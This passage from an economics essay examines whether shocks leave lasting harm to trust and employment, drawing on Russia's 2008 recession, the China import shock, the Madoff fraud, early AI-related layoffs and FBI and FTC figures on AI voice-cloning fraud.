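The effect of income is estimated by comparing regions, so an error concentrated in industrial regions would distort it, while an error shared by all regions would not. In a Caixin blog post summarising the published article, Yu reports that Ananyev and Guriev also applied their method to the change in trust between 2005 and 2008, and found that trust had risen more in the regions the recession later hit hardest. This rules out the objection that industrial regions were already losing trust before the crisis. However, the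 same pattern could appear because the 2008 figures were too high in those regions. Alternatively, the boom in oil and steel may really have raised trust there. In that case income does affect trust, but 2008 was the peak of a boom and a poor guide to the level trust should return to.

The 2013 draft avoids the 2008 figure, and its estimate of the effect of income is about half as large, at 2.6 points of trust for a 10 per cent loss. Without adjustments for other differences between places, the estimate is only 0.4 points and is not statistically distinguishable from zero. It reaches 2.6 after adjustments that include education, murder rates and inequality. In the adjusted results, higher murder rates are associated with more trust, which Ananyev and Guriev suggest may be because people rely on each other where the police are ineffective. There is reasonable evidence that the recession reduced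 trust more in the places that lost more income, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Crimea and the published result

Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, weeks before the follow-up survey, and patriotism surged. In Levada Center polls, the share of Russians who fully trusted the president rose from 55 per cent in 2013 to 79 per cent in 2014. Trust in other people may have risen too, since HSE recorded an increase from 17 to 21 per cent over the same period.

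Patriotism after the annexation may have hidden some of the recession's lasting damage to trust. If it added 4 points everywhere, then without it the regions with a moderate fall would have been 2.5 points below their 2008 level, and those with a large fall 14 points below. An inflated 2008 figure would have had the opposite effect, making the lasting damage look larger than it was. The annexation could explain the gap between the two groups only if it raised trust more in some regions than in others.

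In the earlier summary, Ananyev and Guriev wrote that the recovery "did not restore" trust, and gave figures for the two groups of regions. In the abstract of the 2019 article, they wrote that it "did not fully restore" trust, and did not mention the two groups. The newer wording fits a loss that slowly fades as well as a permanent one, though a change to an abstract is not a retraction. If the two groups were the same size, trust had on average regained about 11 of the 15 points it lost. At that pace, half of the remaining loss would disappear roughly every three years.

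### Why trust might recover slowly

Ananyev explained the loss of trust in Meduza's *A crisis of trust* (2022), an interview about the likely effects of war and sanctions. Somebody with money to spare can risk buying milk from an unfamiliar shop, because she can buy more elsewhere if it is sour, but somebody spending her last roubles has to be suspicious. This kind of caution should end when incomes recover. His second explanation is a form of scarring, which requires no tipping threshold. He argues that people who lose their jobs and feel unfairly treated remember it, and that the memory affects how they deal with employers and others for a long time afterwards.

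In the 2013 draft, people with higher incomes were slightly more trusting, but people living among the better-off were no more trusting than others. Ananyev and Guriev cautiously conclude that a recession reduces trust by making individuals poorer, not by making those around them poorer. If so, there is less reason to expect distrust to sustain itself.

The estimates for personal and town income are hard to reconcile, however. A person with 10 per cent more income was only 0.07 percentage points more likely to trust others, while the same difference in a whole town's income changed trust by 2.6 points. The gap may arise because people become wary when those around them do, which is the strategic complementarity that a threshold requires. But losing a job may also hurt trust far more than having a low income, and the estimate for towns may be too high. Following the same people before and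 after they lose their jobs would be a more direct test of scarring.

### Evidence from other recessions

In *Empirical Analysis of Generalized Trust in Modern Russia*, Kustova and Rozmainsky (2020) used a different survey and reached a different conclusion about the same recession. They reasoned that layoffs and wage cuts mainly affect people of working age, so they used difference-in-differences to compare this group with people who were already over 55 in 2006. Between 2006 and 2012, the share of working-age people who said most people can be trusted fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to the older group, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

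Trust could have fallen in 2009 and recovered by 2012, since the study had no survey in between. Older people may also be a poor comparison group. They lived in the same towns, and many had children who lost work, so if distrust spread from person to person, their trust would have fallen as well. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a large and permanent loss of trust among the people most exposed to the recession.

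Trust apparently rose around the time of Russia's next recession, in 2014 and 2015. Between 2012 and 2016, it rose by nearly 6 points among working-age people relative to the older group. Kustova and Rozmainsky attribute this to Crimea, the Sochi Olympics and state propaganda rather than the recession. HSE's figures also rose after 2014, to between 21 and 28 per cent. But Ananyev told Meduza that in the World Values Survey, an international poll, Russian trust fell from 28 per cent in 2014 to 23 per cent in 2017, which he attributes to declining living standards. When surveys disagree about whether trust rose or fell, a change of a few points between two years is weak evidence of lasting harm.

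Ananyev says trust in Ukraine rose from 23 to 28 per cent over the same years although the economy was stagnant, possibly because the 2014 revolution had brought people together. A recession's effect on trust may therefore depend on what else is happening and on whether people feel they are facing it together. Ananyev expects some recovery to come from people organising for themselves, for instance through chat groups where they share news of where to buy things cheaply.

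Outside Russia and Ukraine, much of the research on the 2008 crisis concerns trust in institutions. Studies that Kustova and Rozmainsky review found that Americans lost confidence in banks and government, while trust in national governments rose in Germany, France, Italy, Britain and Spain. The evidence of lasting effects is better for other attitudes. Ananyev and Guriev cite work by Giuliano and Spilimbergo showing that Americans who grew up during recessions are more likely to favour redistribution. This resembles scarring, since the effect is found in people who were young at the time.

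People can also be wrong about whether trust is falling. In HSE's survey of April and May 2020, early in the pandemic, a third of Russians thought people had come to trust each other less over the previous month. Yet 26 per cent said most people can be trusted, a share well within the range of the previous five years.

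## Job loss from Chinese imports and from AI

Russian output recovered within about three years, but some job losses come from a permanent change. In the 2000s, imports from China undercut American makers of furniture, textiles and many other goods, and those imports have stayed high. Nearly a decade after the imports stopped gaining market share, a smaller share of people had jobs in the places that used to make those goods. Economists have followed the places and the workers for almost twenty years, so the episode gives some idea of the lasting effects a wave of job losses from AI might have.

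### Measuring exposure to imports

China began opening its economy to foreign trade in the early 1990s and joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021), in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, measured how hard the resulting imports hit each of 722 American commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most residents also work. Their measure is

exposure = the sum, over all industries, of (share of local workers in the industry) × (growth in Chinese imports as a percentage of the American market for its goods)

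Suppose 10 per cent of an area's workers make furniture and 5 per cent make clothes. If Chinese imports grow by 20 per cent of the American furniture market and 30 per cent of the clothing market, the area's exposure is 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 percentage points. An area that depends on hospitals and oil wells for jobs has an exposure close to zero.

Imports can also rise because Americans are buying more, which would be a sign of a healthy economy. To exclude this, Autor and colleagues used China's exports to eight other rich countries to predict each American industry's imports from China. Better Chinese factories would raise sales in all of these countries, but a change in American demand would not.

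By 2019, an area at the 75th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports had lost about 12 more manufacturing jobs per 1,000 working-age people than an area at the 25th percentile. Its total employment had fallen by almost as much, so other sectors had absorbed hardly any of the loss. In household surveys, the effect on total employment was about 30 per cent smaller. Income per head had grown 1.8 percentage points less in the more exposed area. That gap had been about 2.4 points in 2015, and the 2019 estimate is just short of statistical significance at the usual level, so incomes may have been starting to recover.

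### Why people stayed where they were

Autor and colleagues found that few people left the areas exposed to Chinese imports. Foreign-born workers and Americans aged 25 to 39 moved away in noticeable numbers, but most others stayed. Economists had expected workers who lost their jobs, such as furniture makers in North Carolina, to move or change trades, so that wages might dip slightly everywhere but no single town would suffer badly. Government benefits rose a little in the exposed areas, mainly through retirement and disability programmes.

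Two areas of North Carolina, both among the most exposed in the country to Chinese imports, show what made some places more vulnerable. In 2000, 43 per cent of working-age people in North Hickory had manufacturing jobs and 16 per cent had a university degree, compared with 17 per cent and 34 per cent in Raleigh-Cary. Nationally, places with many graduates also lost factory jobs, but people moved away and the share of residents in work eventually rose. In places with few graduates, the population stayed about the same and employment fell by more than the number of factory jobs lost, which means other local businesses were cutting jobs too.

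Dependence on a few industries may also have made matters worse. When a furniture plant closes, nearby makers of plywood and screws lose business. If they close too, the area becomes less attractive to other manufacturers, so the decline would reinforce itself. More specialised areas seemed to fare worse, but for most years and outcomes Autor and colleagues could not rule out that the difference was due to chance.

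In *Comments and Discussion*, a response published with the study, Bertrand suggests several reasons why people did not move. House prices collapsed in the recession of 2008 and 2009, so many owners could not sell for enough to repay their mortgages. Housing in successful cities had become expensive. Poorer families also rely on relatives for help that the American government doesn't provide, which they would lose by moving away.

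The same recession made losing a job more damaging. Bertrand cites research by Davis and von Wachter on mass layoffs, which found that workers laid off when unemployment was below 6 per cent lost about a seventh of their income over the next twenty years. The loss was twice as large when unemployment was above 8 per cent. The recession also tended to hit hardest in the areas most exposed to Chinese imports, so some of the lasting damage may come from the combination of the two shocks.

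Policy probably also mattered. German companies, especially those already running large apprenticeship programmes, retrained many workers whose routine jobs had disappeared. The United States spends about 0.1 per cent of its output on helping unemployed people into work, compared with an average of 0.65 per cent among rich countries. But Germany also sold far more to China than the United States did, so retraining doesn't fully explain its easier adjustment.

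### A cause that never went away

Chinese competition levelled off around 2010. China supplied 23.4 per cent of American manufacturing imports in 2010 and 23.6 per cent in 2018. Because the competition that destroyed the factory jobs continued, their absence is not evidence of hysteresis. It is more surprising that so many people still had no work at all after nine years in which to find other jobs or move.

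Bertrand doubts that import competition had stopped growing. Imports from Vietnam and other low-wage countries in Asia kept rising after 2010, and some came from Chinese companies that had moved production there. If these goods competed with industries in the same American towns, the study was measuring the effects of a continuing shock. Autor and colleagues reply that the increase was small. The Southeast Asian countries' share of manufacturing imports rose from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent between 2010 and 2018. But they did not check which towns the increase affected.

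They also compared the import shock with the decline of coal mining after 1980 and the recession of 2008 and 2009. The table uses their estimates of how much each shock lowered the share of working-age people with jobs, and shows how much of the worst effect remained later.

| Shock | Did the cause go away? | Year of worst effect | Share of the worst effect still present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese imports | No, they levelled off around 2010 | 2017 | 91% in 2019 |
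| Decline of coal | No, coal jobs fell again after 2011 | 2003 | 81% in 2006, about 40% in 2019 |
| Recession of 2008–09 | Yes, in 2009 | 2009 | Under a third in 2016, 48% in 2019 |

Coal employment fell from 263,600 in 1979 to 80,400 in 2000, and mining areas still had unusually low employment a quarter of a century after the decline began, although the estimates for the years closest to 2019 are imprecise. Local job loss can therefore last for decades, but coal, like the import shock, is limited as evidence about a temporary disruption because demand for miners never came back.

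Of the three, only the recession ended, and only its effect shrank by more than two-thirds within seven years. The effect then grew again, but Autor and colleagues point out that the areas involved were gaining population quickly, which lowers the share of people in work even when jobs are plentiful. Many of these areas had also had an unsustainable building boom before 2006, so employment was unlikely to return fully to its level at that time. The comparison suggests that local employment recovers much better when the cause of the job losses disappears.

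In 2018 the United States began putting tariffs on Chinese goods, a partial attempt to remove the cause of the job losses. *On the persistence of the China shock* (2021), a Brookings summary of the study, reports that the tariffs appear to have raised the prices of American-made goods without adding jobs in the protected industries. This is what one would expect if the lost factories, suppliers and skills could not easily return, and it is the closest this episode comes to evidence of hysteresis. The evidence is weak, however, because the tariffs were recent and buyers could turn to other foreign suppliers.

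### Smaller estimates

Other economists think the import shock itself was smaller than Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated in a 2013 study, which put the national loss at 982,000 manufacturing jobs. *You Autor Know* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, reviews later research that disputes that estimate. It gives the example of two areas with 20,000 manufacturing workers each, one in the most exposed tenth of areas and the other in the least exposed tenth. The 2013 estimates imply that the more exposed area would have had about 2,700 fewer manufacturing workers than the other by 2007.

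Three studies each cut that figure by more than half by changing the method. Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel made two statistical corrections, which reduced the estimated job loss by 55 per cent. Jakubik and Stolzenburg counted only the value added outside the United States, since many Chinese goods contain American parts, and this also reduced the estimate by 55 per cent. Bloom and colleagues used only the years with the most reliable data on businesses, which reduced it by 58 per cent. Nobody has yet made all of these changes at once.

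These corrections concern the years up to 2007, so they affect the size of the initial loss more than how long it lasted. Bloom and colleagues raise a more serious challenge. They found that new jobs outside manufacturing more than made up for the factory jobs lost in exposed areas. Autor and colleagues did not find this on average, but both groups agree that areas with many graduates more than made up their losses and areas with few did not.

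The national total is harder to estimate, because a comparison between areas misses any benefit they all shared, such as cheap Chinese parts for manufacturers. AEI also argues that without China, other countries or machines would have taken many of the same jobs. The share of working-age Americans in manufacturing fell by 1.9 per cent a year between 1969 and 1999 and by 2.0 per cent a year over the next two decades. These similar rates make it doubtful that Chinese imports explain most of the national decline, though they don't show that places like North Hickory recovered.

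### New workers in the old towns

*Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) uses government records that follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019. The records can show whether a town's recovery came from the people who had lost their jobs or from other people.

The exposed places did regain jobs. NBER's research summary *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition* reports that, relative to a less exposed area, total employment in a more exposed area fell at first, began to recover around 2009 and by 2019 had grown by about 2 per cent of the initial working-age population. The growth was mostly in services such as shops, restaurants, schools and health care. Young people starting their first jobs and immigrants filled most of the new positions, which generally paid less than manufacturing. Women gained more than men, and graduates gained more than people without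 degrees.

This seems to contradict the earlier finding that employment had not recovered by 2019, but the two studies divide by different things. Imagine a town with 1,000 working-age adults and 700 jobs. If it later has 1,060 adults and 720 jobs, it has gained 20 jobs, but the share of adults in work has fallen from 70 to 68 per cent. (The studies do disagree somewhat about population. The earlier one found a small and uncertain decline in exposed areas, while the later one found that they kept more people than other areas did.)

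The original manufacturing workers recovered less well. For each standard deviation of exposure, the share of them in work had fallen by about 1 percentage point by 2010. Most of that gap had closed by 2019, but the workers were less likely to be in manufacturing and more likely to be in local service work. They were also less likely to have moved to another area. Low earners did worst, while the highest-paid third had almost caught up. Autor and colleagues report in the working-paper version of *Places versus people* that these workers never fully made up their lost earnings.

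Much of the lasting harm therefore looks like scarring, since newcomers found work in the same towns. Their jobs were often worse than the old factory jobs, so the local economy had changed for them too. But joblessness did not pass from one generation to the next the way a bad reputation does in Tirole's model.

### From lost jobs to distrust

Losing a job can also make people less trusting. *(Dis)placing trust* (2015), by the sociologist James Laurence, studied a group of British people born in 1958. Those who lost a job through redundancy or restructuring between the ages of 33 and 50 were less likely to trust others, and the difference lasted at least nine years. It was larger among people to whom work mattered more. This supports Ananyev's suggestion about Russia that people remember being treated unfairly long after they find another job.

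The import shock also damaged family life. Autor and colleagues summarise research showing that exposed areas had fewer marriages, more single parents and more children in poverty, along with more deaths from drugs and alcohol, especially among young men. Much of this research covers only the years up to about 2007, so it doesn't show whether the harms lasted. Some could still outlive the job losses, because a child who grows up poor may learn less at school and earn less as an adult.

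Other studies link import competition to support for more extreme politics, which the changes in the workforce may help explain. According to Autor and colleagues, the odds that a worker was a white, American-born man without a degree fell by about 6 per cent for each standard deviation of exposure. These men stayed in the same towns and saw younger people, women and immigrants take the new jobs. AEI thinks the job losses were too small to have produced a political backlash alone, since it finds a difference of only 14 manufacturing jobs per 1,000 working-age people even between the most and least exposed areas. But people who keep their jobs can still resent what has happened to their town.

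None of these studies tested whether the neighbours and children of displaced workers also became distrustful, so the findings don't establish that distrust became self-reinforcing. Even if the distrust is only scarring, limited to the displaced workers themselves, it might take forty years to fade.

### AI layoffs so far

AI has not caused mass unemployment in the United States. The unemployment rate was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Lichtenberg reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, about 5,000 a month. Employers announced a record 38,579 such cuts in May 2026 but 1,265 in October, the fewest in any month that year.

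The count leaves out companies that froze hiring or didn't replace people who left. It may also include layoffs that had other causes, since companies look better blaming AI than admitting they hired too many people. In June, Goldman used its own model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries. The bank also estimates that construction employment connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend, though that work ends when the buildings are finished.

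Layoffs on this scale could hardly change national levels of trust. The United States has more than 250 million adults, so even if all 208,000 people had gone from trusting others to distrusting them, the share of adults who trust others would have fallen by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The losses could become much larger. Goldman forecasts that AI could displace one in 11 workers (Lichtenberg, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, 2026). If losing a job made each of them 5 percentage points less likely to trust others, average trust among all workers would fall by less than half a point, unless the distrust spread to people who had kept their jobs. Goldman also finds that companies tend to delay automation layoffs until recessions. That would be the worst time for the workers, judging by Davis and von Wachter's findings on losing a job when unemployment is high.

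There are early signs of lasting harm to people who lose AI-exposed jobs, meaning jobs with many tasks that AI could do or speed up. Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026) reports a comparison by Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei between people who have lost such jobs since 2025 and people who lost other jobs. Those from AI-exposed jobs took about a month longer to find new work and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Mei found effects of similar size in earlier waves of technological change, when workers' earnings also grew more slowly for years afterward. But it is too early to observe long-term earnings after an AI layoff, and some people in exposed jobs presumably lost them for reasons other than AI.

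### The missing junior jobs

The clearest change is in hiring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent.

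Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by 6 per cent. The decline among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring rather than more dismissals, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment was steady or rising in occupations where people use AI mostly to support their own work.

Critics doubt that AI is responsible. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. The risk levelled off after the release, though AI kept improving and spreading. Changes in the risk also closely followed interest rates, and once Frank and colleagues accounted for those rates, they found no clear additional change after the release. Students who graduated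 from 2021 onward entered exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates, and that gap also opened before the release.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap for young workers has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Interest rates also don't obviously explain why young workers fell behind mainly in jobs that people use AI to automate. But the researchers accept that some of the trends began before ChatGPT, that the gap shrinks when they adjust for education, and that it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records. They present their results as a description of what has happened, not as proof that AI caused it.

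Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tested the pattern on public data. They compared the change in young workers' employment in exposed and other industries, then subtracted the same comparison for older workers. By this measure, young workers in exposed industries had fallen behind by about 16 per cent. But they also found falls of about 15 and 18 per cent when they applied the same classification to the downturns that began in 2001 and 2008, long before ChatGPT existed. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those downturns, whereas recently their employment has held up.

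Evidence from other countries is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a Danish study that found no discernible link between AI and total employment, and a British study that found firms highly exposed to AI had slowed hiring, particularly of junior staff.

How long the harm will last depends on which explanation is right. If high interest rates and cautious hiring are keeping young people out of jobs, firms should start hiring them again when conditions improve, as they did after earlier recessions. But if AI is doing the junior work, an economic recovery may not help. The available evidence suggests that AI is contributing, but doesn't yet show how much.

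### Different workers and different places

The import shock fell on factory workers, many of whom had no degree and lived in smaller towns in the Southeast and Midwest. According to Lichtenberg, Goldman sees losses from AI in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Women are, on average, more exposed to AI than men. There is little evidence yet on which cities AI will affect most, though Frank and colleagues found that unemployment risk in computing jobs rose in a few states, including California and Washington, after ChatGPT's release.

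If AI mainly affects educated workers in large cities, they may recover better than workers in the factory towns did. Areas with many graduates adjusted more easily to Chinese imports, and in Goldman's research on earlier technologies, young, urban and university-educated workers lost about half as much income over ten years as others. But those graduates could move into growing professions, and there may be fewer of these if AI reduces hiring in many professions at once.

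The two shocks have also affected different generations. Imports did the most damage to people who already had jobs, and newcomers led the recovery. With AI, experienced workers have mostly kept their jobs so far, while newcomers have had trouble getting hired. People learn the work in junior jobs, so if firms stopped training junior staff for ten years, they would later be short of experienced workers, even if they had resumed normal hiring by then.

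AI may also displace workers faster. Chinese import competition took most of a decade to peak, and new factories take time to open, whereas a company can give thousands of employees new software in a day. Yet firms have been slow to cut staff. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman expects another year of little hiring and little firing. A slow change would give people more time to retrain, but it may also be harder to notice, because companies don't announce the jobs they decide not to fill.

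### Whether the work would return

If governments withdrew the software completely, companies would again need people to answer customers and write advertisements. This work requires only a desk and a computer, so it could restart much more quickly than a furniture plant whose machines and suppliers have gone. Some of it might move abroad. Some former employees would have retired or settled into other work, and students are already choosing subjects that lead to less exposed jobs. The resulting staff shortages should raise pay and draw people back, so employment would probably recover within several years, although workers would not get back the earnings they had lost in the meantime.

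Governments are more likely to restrict AI than to withdraw it. Rules against fraud, forgery or dangerous systems would leave most office uses legal, and a safe, well-monitored program can still do a job for less than a person's wage. AI would therefore keep displacing workers, as Chinese imports did. Limiting AI's other harms would do little for a town that had lost its main employer. Brookings reports that Autor and colleagues recommend encouraging new jobs in places with chronic joblessness, whether trade or technology caused it.

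## Fraud, from the Madoff collapse to AI impersonation

Bernard Madoff's investment business in New York collapsed in December 2008, when his son turned him in. It was a Ponzi scheme, much like Albania's pyramid schemes, but American police, courts and banks kept working when it failed. *Trust Busting* (Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker, 2018) examined whether people who had lost nothing to Madoff also withdrew their money from other investment advisers.

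### Measuring exposure by where victims lived

A bankruptcy court released the names and addresses of Madoff's clients in February 2009. Without duplicates, the list had 10,276 names at 5,907 addresses, mostly in the Northeast, southeast Florida and parts of California. Gurun and colleagues reasoned that people who lived near many victims were more likely to know one, or at least to hear about the fraud. States with more victims also had more internet searches for Madoff's name in 2009, which supports this reasoning.

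The researchers measured an adviser's exposure in two ways. The first is the number of victims in the postal areas where the adviser has offices. The second is the number of victims per 1,000 people across all the states where the adviser has at least five clients. An adviser whose clients live in two states with 500 victims and 10 million people between them would score 0.05, which is close to the average.

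Gurun and colleagues then used difference-in-differences to compare changes in the money that more and less exposed advisers managed. They left out firms known to have invested with Madoff. They also left out 2008, because the news broke close to the date of many firms' annual figures. The main comparison is therefore of 2006 and 2007 with 2009 and 2010.

The financial crisis could also explain the findings, because Madoff's clients tended to be old and rich, and such people might have moved their savings somewhere safer in late 2008 even if he had been honest. The researchers therefore compared advisers within the same state and year, and matched exposed areas with others of similar age, wealth and religious make-up. The results barely changed. Residents of areas with many Madoff victims had not behaved unusually after the technology crash of 2000, which suggests that they were not simply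 more nervous investors.

### Withdrawals by people who had lost nothing

Advisers with at least one victim near their offices managed about 6.7 per cent less money than they otherwise would have. Each standard deviation of exposure, measured by clients' states, reduced the money an adviser managed by 4.9 per cent. Applied to every adviser in the sample, that comes to 363 billion dollars. Other versions of the calculation give 318 to 430 billion dollars. Gurun and colleagues used the highest figure in a summary of an earlier draft.

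Madoff's victims running short of money could not explain most of the estimated withdrawals, because the 17 billion dollars in restitution ordered by the court was less than 5 per cent of that total. The total is an extrapolation, though, and it counts only the extra withdrawals in places with more victims. If the news also alarmed investors in places with no victims, the true figure is higher.

Some of the money went into banks. Deposits rose by about 4 per cent more in postal areas with at least one victim than in similar areas with none, or by about 97 billion dollars in all. That accounts for 27 per cent of the withdrawals, and nobody knows where the rest went. (Congress had also raised the limit on insured deposits from 100,000 to 250,000 dollars in October 2008, which would have drawn money into banks in rich areas anyway. The comparison between equally rich areas should remove most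 of that effect.)

The withdrawals put some firms out of business. About 2.7 per cent of advisers closed in 2009 or 2010, and a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised the chance of closing by 1.2 percentage points, a relative increase of 44 per cent. Almost all of the extra closures were among advisers to private funds, whose business most resembled Madoff's.

Distrust seems to have spread mainly between people who knew each other. The extra growth in deposits was more than 5 per cent in postal areas where victims lived and nearly 3 per cent where the closest victim was within ten miles. There was no effect beyond ten miles, although people there would have seen much the same local news. Withdrawals from advisers were also concentrated in states with many victims and a large Jewish population. Madoff was Jewish and had found many of his clients through Jewish charities and social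 circles, so news of the fraud probably spread through the same connections that had helped him win trust.

### Why financial planners lost fewer clients

Advisers who also helped clients plan for retirement, school fees or a house lost much less of the money they managed than those who only managed investments. Among advisers who did not hold their clients' assets themselves, a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure reduced the money they managed by about 6 per cent if they had no planning service and about 1.4 per cent if they had one.

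Gurun and colleagues explain this with a theory by Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, who compare investment managers to doctors. Clients cannot easily judge a manager's skill, so they pay for somebody whose reassurance makes them comfortable with risk. A scandal at another firm does little to change the trust of a client who has spent hours discussing her family's future with her adviser. In Tirole's model of group reputations, honest newcomers suffer because employers cannot tell them apart from older members who cheated. A client who knows her adviser personally can tell him apart from the cheats, or at least feels that she can.

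However, the advisers did not offer planning at random. Those who did mostly served ordinary households, and Madoff's firm offered no planning, so their clients may have stayed simply because their adviser's business was so unlike his. These clients may also have been slower to move money in general.

Custody of clients' money makes it easy for an adviser to steal. Yet advisers with custody did not lose significantly more than those without it, perhaps because few clients understood why custody mattered. If so, clients responded more to how well they knew their adviser than to how easily he could steal from them.

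### How long the withdrawals lasted

The main results cover only the two years after the fraud came to light, but Gurun and colleagues also estimated the effects separately for each year up to 2012. Exposed advisers lost an unusual amount of money in 2009 and showed no sign of regaining it over the next three years, even as markets recovered. Bank deposits in exposed areas kept growing unusually fast until 2011 and did not fall back in 2012.

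The lack of a recovery over four years does not show that the change was permanent. If half of the lost money were to return over ten years, exposed advisers would regain only about a third of a percentage point of their assets in the first year. The main estimate has a standard error of about 2 points, so a recovery that slow would be very hard to detect.

There is also little reason to think this distrust sustained itself. A saver who moves her money to a bank doesn't make keeping an adviser much riskier for her neighbour, unless so many clients leave that the adviser has to close. Inertia could explain much of the persistence, since people who have moved their savings often leave them there.

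Some of the caution may have been sensible. Gurun and colleagues acknowledge that investors may have learned that theft was more likely than they had thought. But the caution was also expensive, because people who had already moved into cash missed the 28 per cent return on American shares in 2009.

### Impersonation with cloned voices and faces

Madoff spent years building the relationships he exploited, but with AI, a stranger can impersonate someone the victim already trusts in an afternoon. In a *distress scam*, the caller uses a relative's cloned voice to report an accident or an arrest and ask for money at once. Other scammers forge an email from a chief executive asking an employee to transfer funds, then confirm the request with a call in the executive's voice. Scammers also use fake videos of celebrities and business leaders, on social media or in video calls, to advertise investment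 clubs that don't exist. Some impostors use altered video in job interviews, usually to get inside a company's computer network.

Both kinds of impersonation depend on the victim acting before checking. The FBI warns that AI-generated material is now often hard to identify. It advises people to pause over anything that provokes strong emotion and verify it through a channel they already know. People usually check by calling back on a known number, so this defence against telephone fraud works only if someone answers.

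### How much of the loss comes from AI

In its report for 2025, the FBI began separately counting complaints that mention AI. According to PPC Land, an advertising trade site, the FBI received 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime, with losses of 20.9 billion dollars, 26 per cent more than the year before. Of these complaints, 22,364 (about 2 per cent) mentioned AI, with losses of 893 million dollars (about 4 per cent of the total).

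The share varies by type of crime. The totals below come from the FBI and the AI figures from PPC Land.

| Type of fraud | Total losses, 2025 | Losses in complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email | $3 billion | $30 million | 1% |
| Technical support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 1% |
| Romance and confidence | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
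| Employment | $363 million | almost $13 million | 4% |
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4% |

People reported losing a little more than 5 million dollars to distress scams with cloned voices, the kind that did the damage in the imagined town. That is less than one dollar in every 4,000 of the total reported losses.

The FBI applies the AI label only when the complainant mentions AI. A victim who never realised a voice was fake would not mention it, which is why SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the 893 million dollars a floor. Losses in which criminals used AI probably were at least that large, but the losses that AI caused may have been smaller. Many people lost money to false relatives and false brokers before voice cloning existed, and some of the 2025 victims would have believed a cruder lie. The label could also cover ordinary frauds that merely claimed to offer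 an AI trading program, which might help explain why investment schemes make up 71 per cent of the AI losses.

*Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (beSpacific, 2026) reports the Consumer Federation of America's estimate that online crime truly cost 148 billion dollars in 2025, including 6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud. Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, so AI's share stays at about 4 per cent. The group seems to have scaled everything up by the same factor, so its estimate adds little information about AI.

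Figures from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, show how fast fraud is growing but not how much AI contributes. The FTC received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, up from just over $12 billion in 2024. It reports elsewhere that losses to impostors reached $3.5 billion, nearly three times as much as in 2020. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* notes that the FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies. The same loss may therefore appear in both the FTC's and the FBI's totals, so the two should not be added together. The article also quotes an FTC official who says that reported losses are only a fraction of the real ones.

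Much of the growth in fraud needed no advanced technology. Reports of people impersonating the government rose by 40 per cent in 2025, which the FTC (2026) attributes partly to text messages about unpaid road tolls. PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says* reports that fraudsters most often made contact by text message, while social media led to the largest losses. Most of the fraud that makes people wary would continue even if AI fraud stopped.

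### Letting the phone ring

Americans were avoiding calls from strangers well before criminals could clone voices. In a Pew Research Center survey in July 2020, only 19 per cent of adults said they generally answered mobile calls from unknown numbers. 67 per cent said they didn't answer but checked any voicemail, and 14 per cent ignored the voicemail too.

Opinion pollsters met the same reluctance earlier. Pew completed interviews with 36 per cent of the households it tried to reach by telephone in 1997, 9 per cent in 2012 and 6 per cent in 2018. Robocalls (automated junk calls) probably contributed to the last part of the decline. But most of the decline came before robocalls became as common as they are now, and response rates also fall when people pick up and then refuse to take part. Caller identification, mobile phones and weariness with surveys must explain much of it.

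Robocallers often *spoof* their number, displaying a false one, perhaps with the same area code as the person they are calling. To make calls more trustworthy, the United States has required large phone companies since the end of June 2021 to authenticate calls on the internet-based parts of their networks. The company where a call begins attaches a digital signature that shows how confident the company is that the caller is allowed to use the number. The company that delivers the call checks the signature and can mark the call as verified or warn that it may be spam.

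A call's signature verifies the number but not the person using it. A fraudster who rents a real number can make a properly signed call, so authentication works only if dishonest firms cannot easily get numbers. Phillips (2026) reports in *Fed up with robocalls?* that the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American phone companies, voted in November 2026 to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American phone numbers.

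There is no good evidence that authentication has led people to start answering calls again. Official figures cover complaints and industry figures cover calls, but neither includes how often people pick up. Pew ran its survey a year before the rule, so repeating its question now would be a simple first check.

### When honest callers give up

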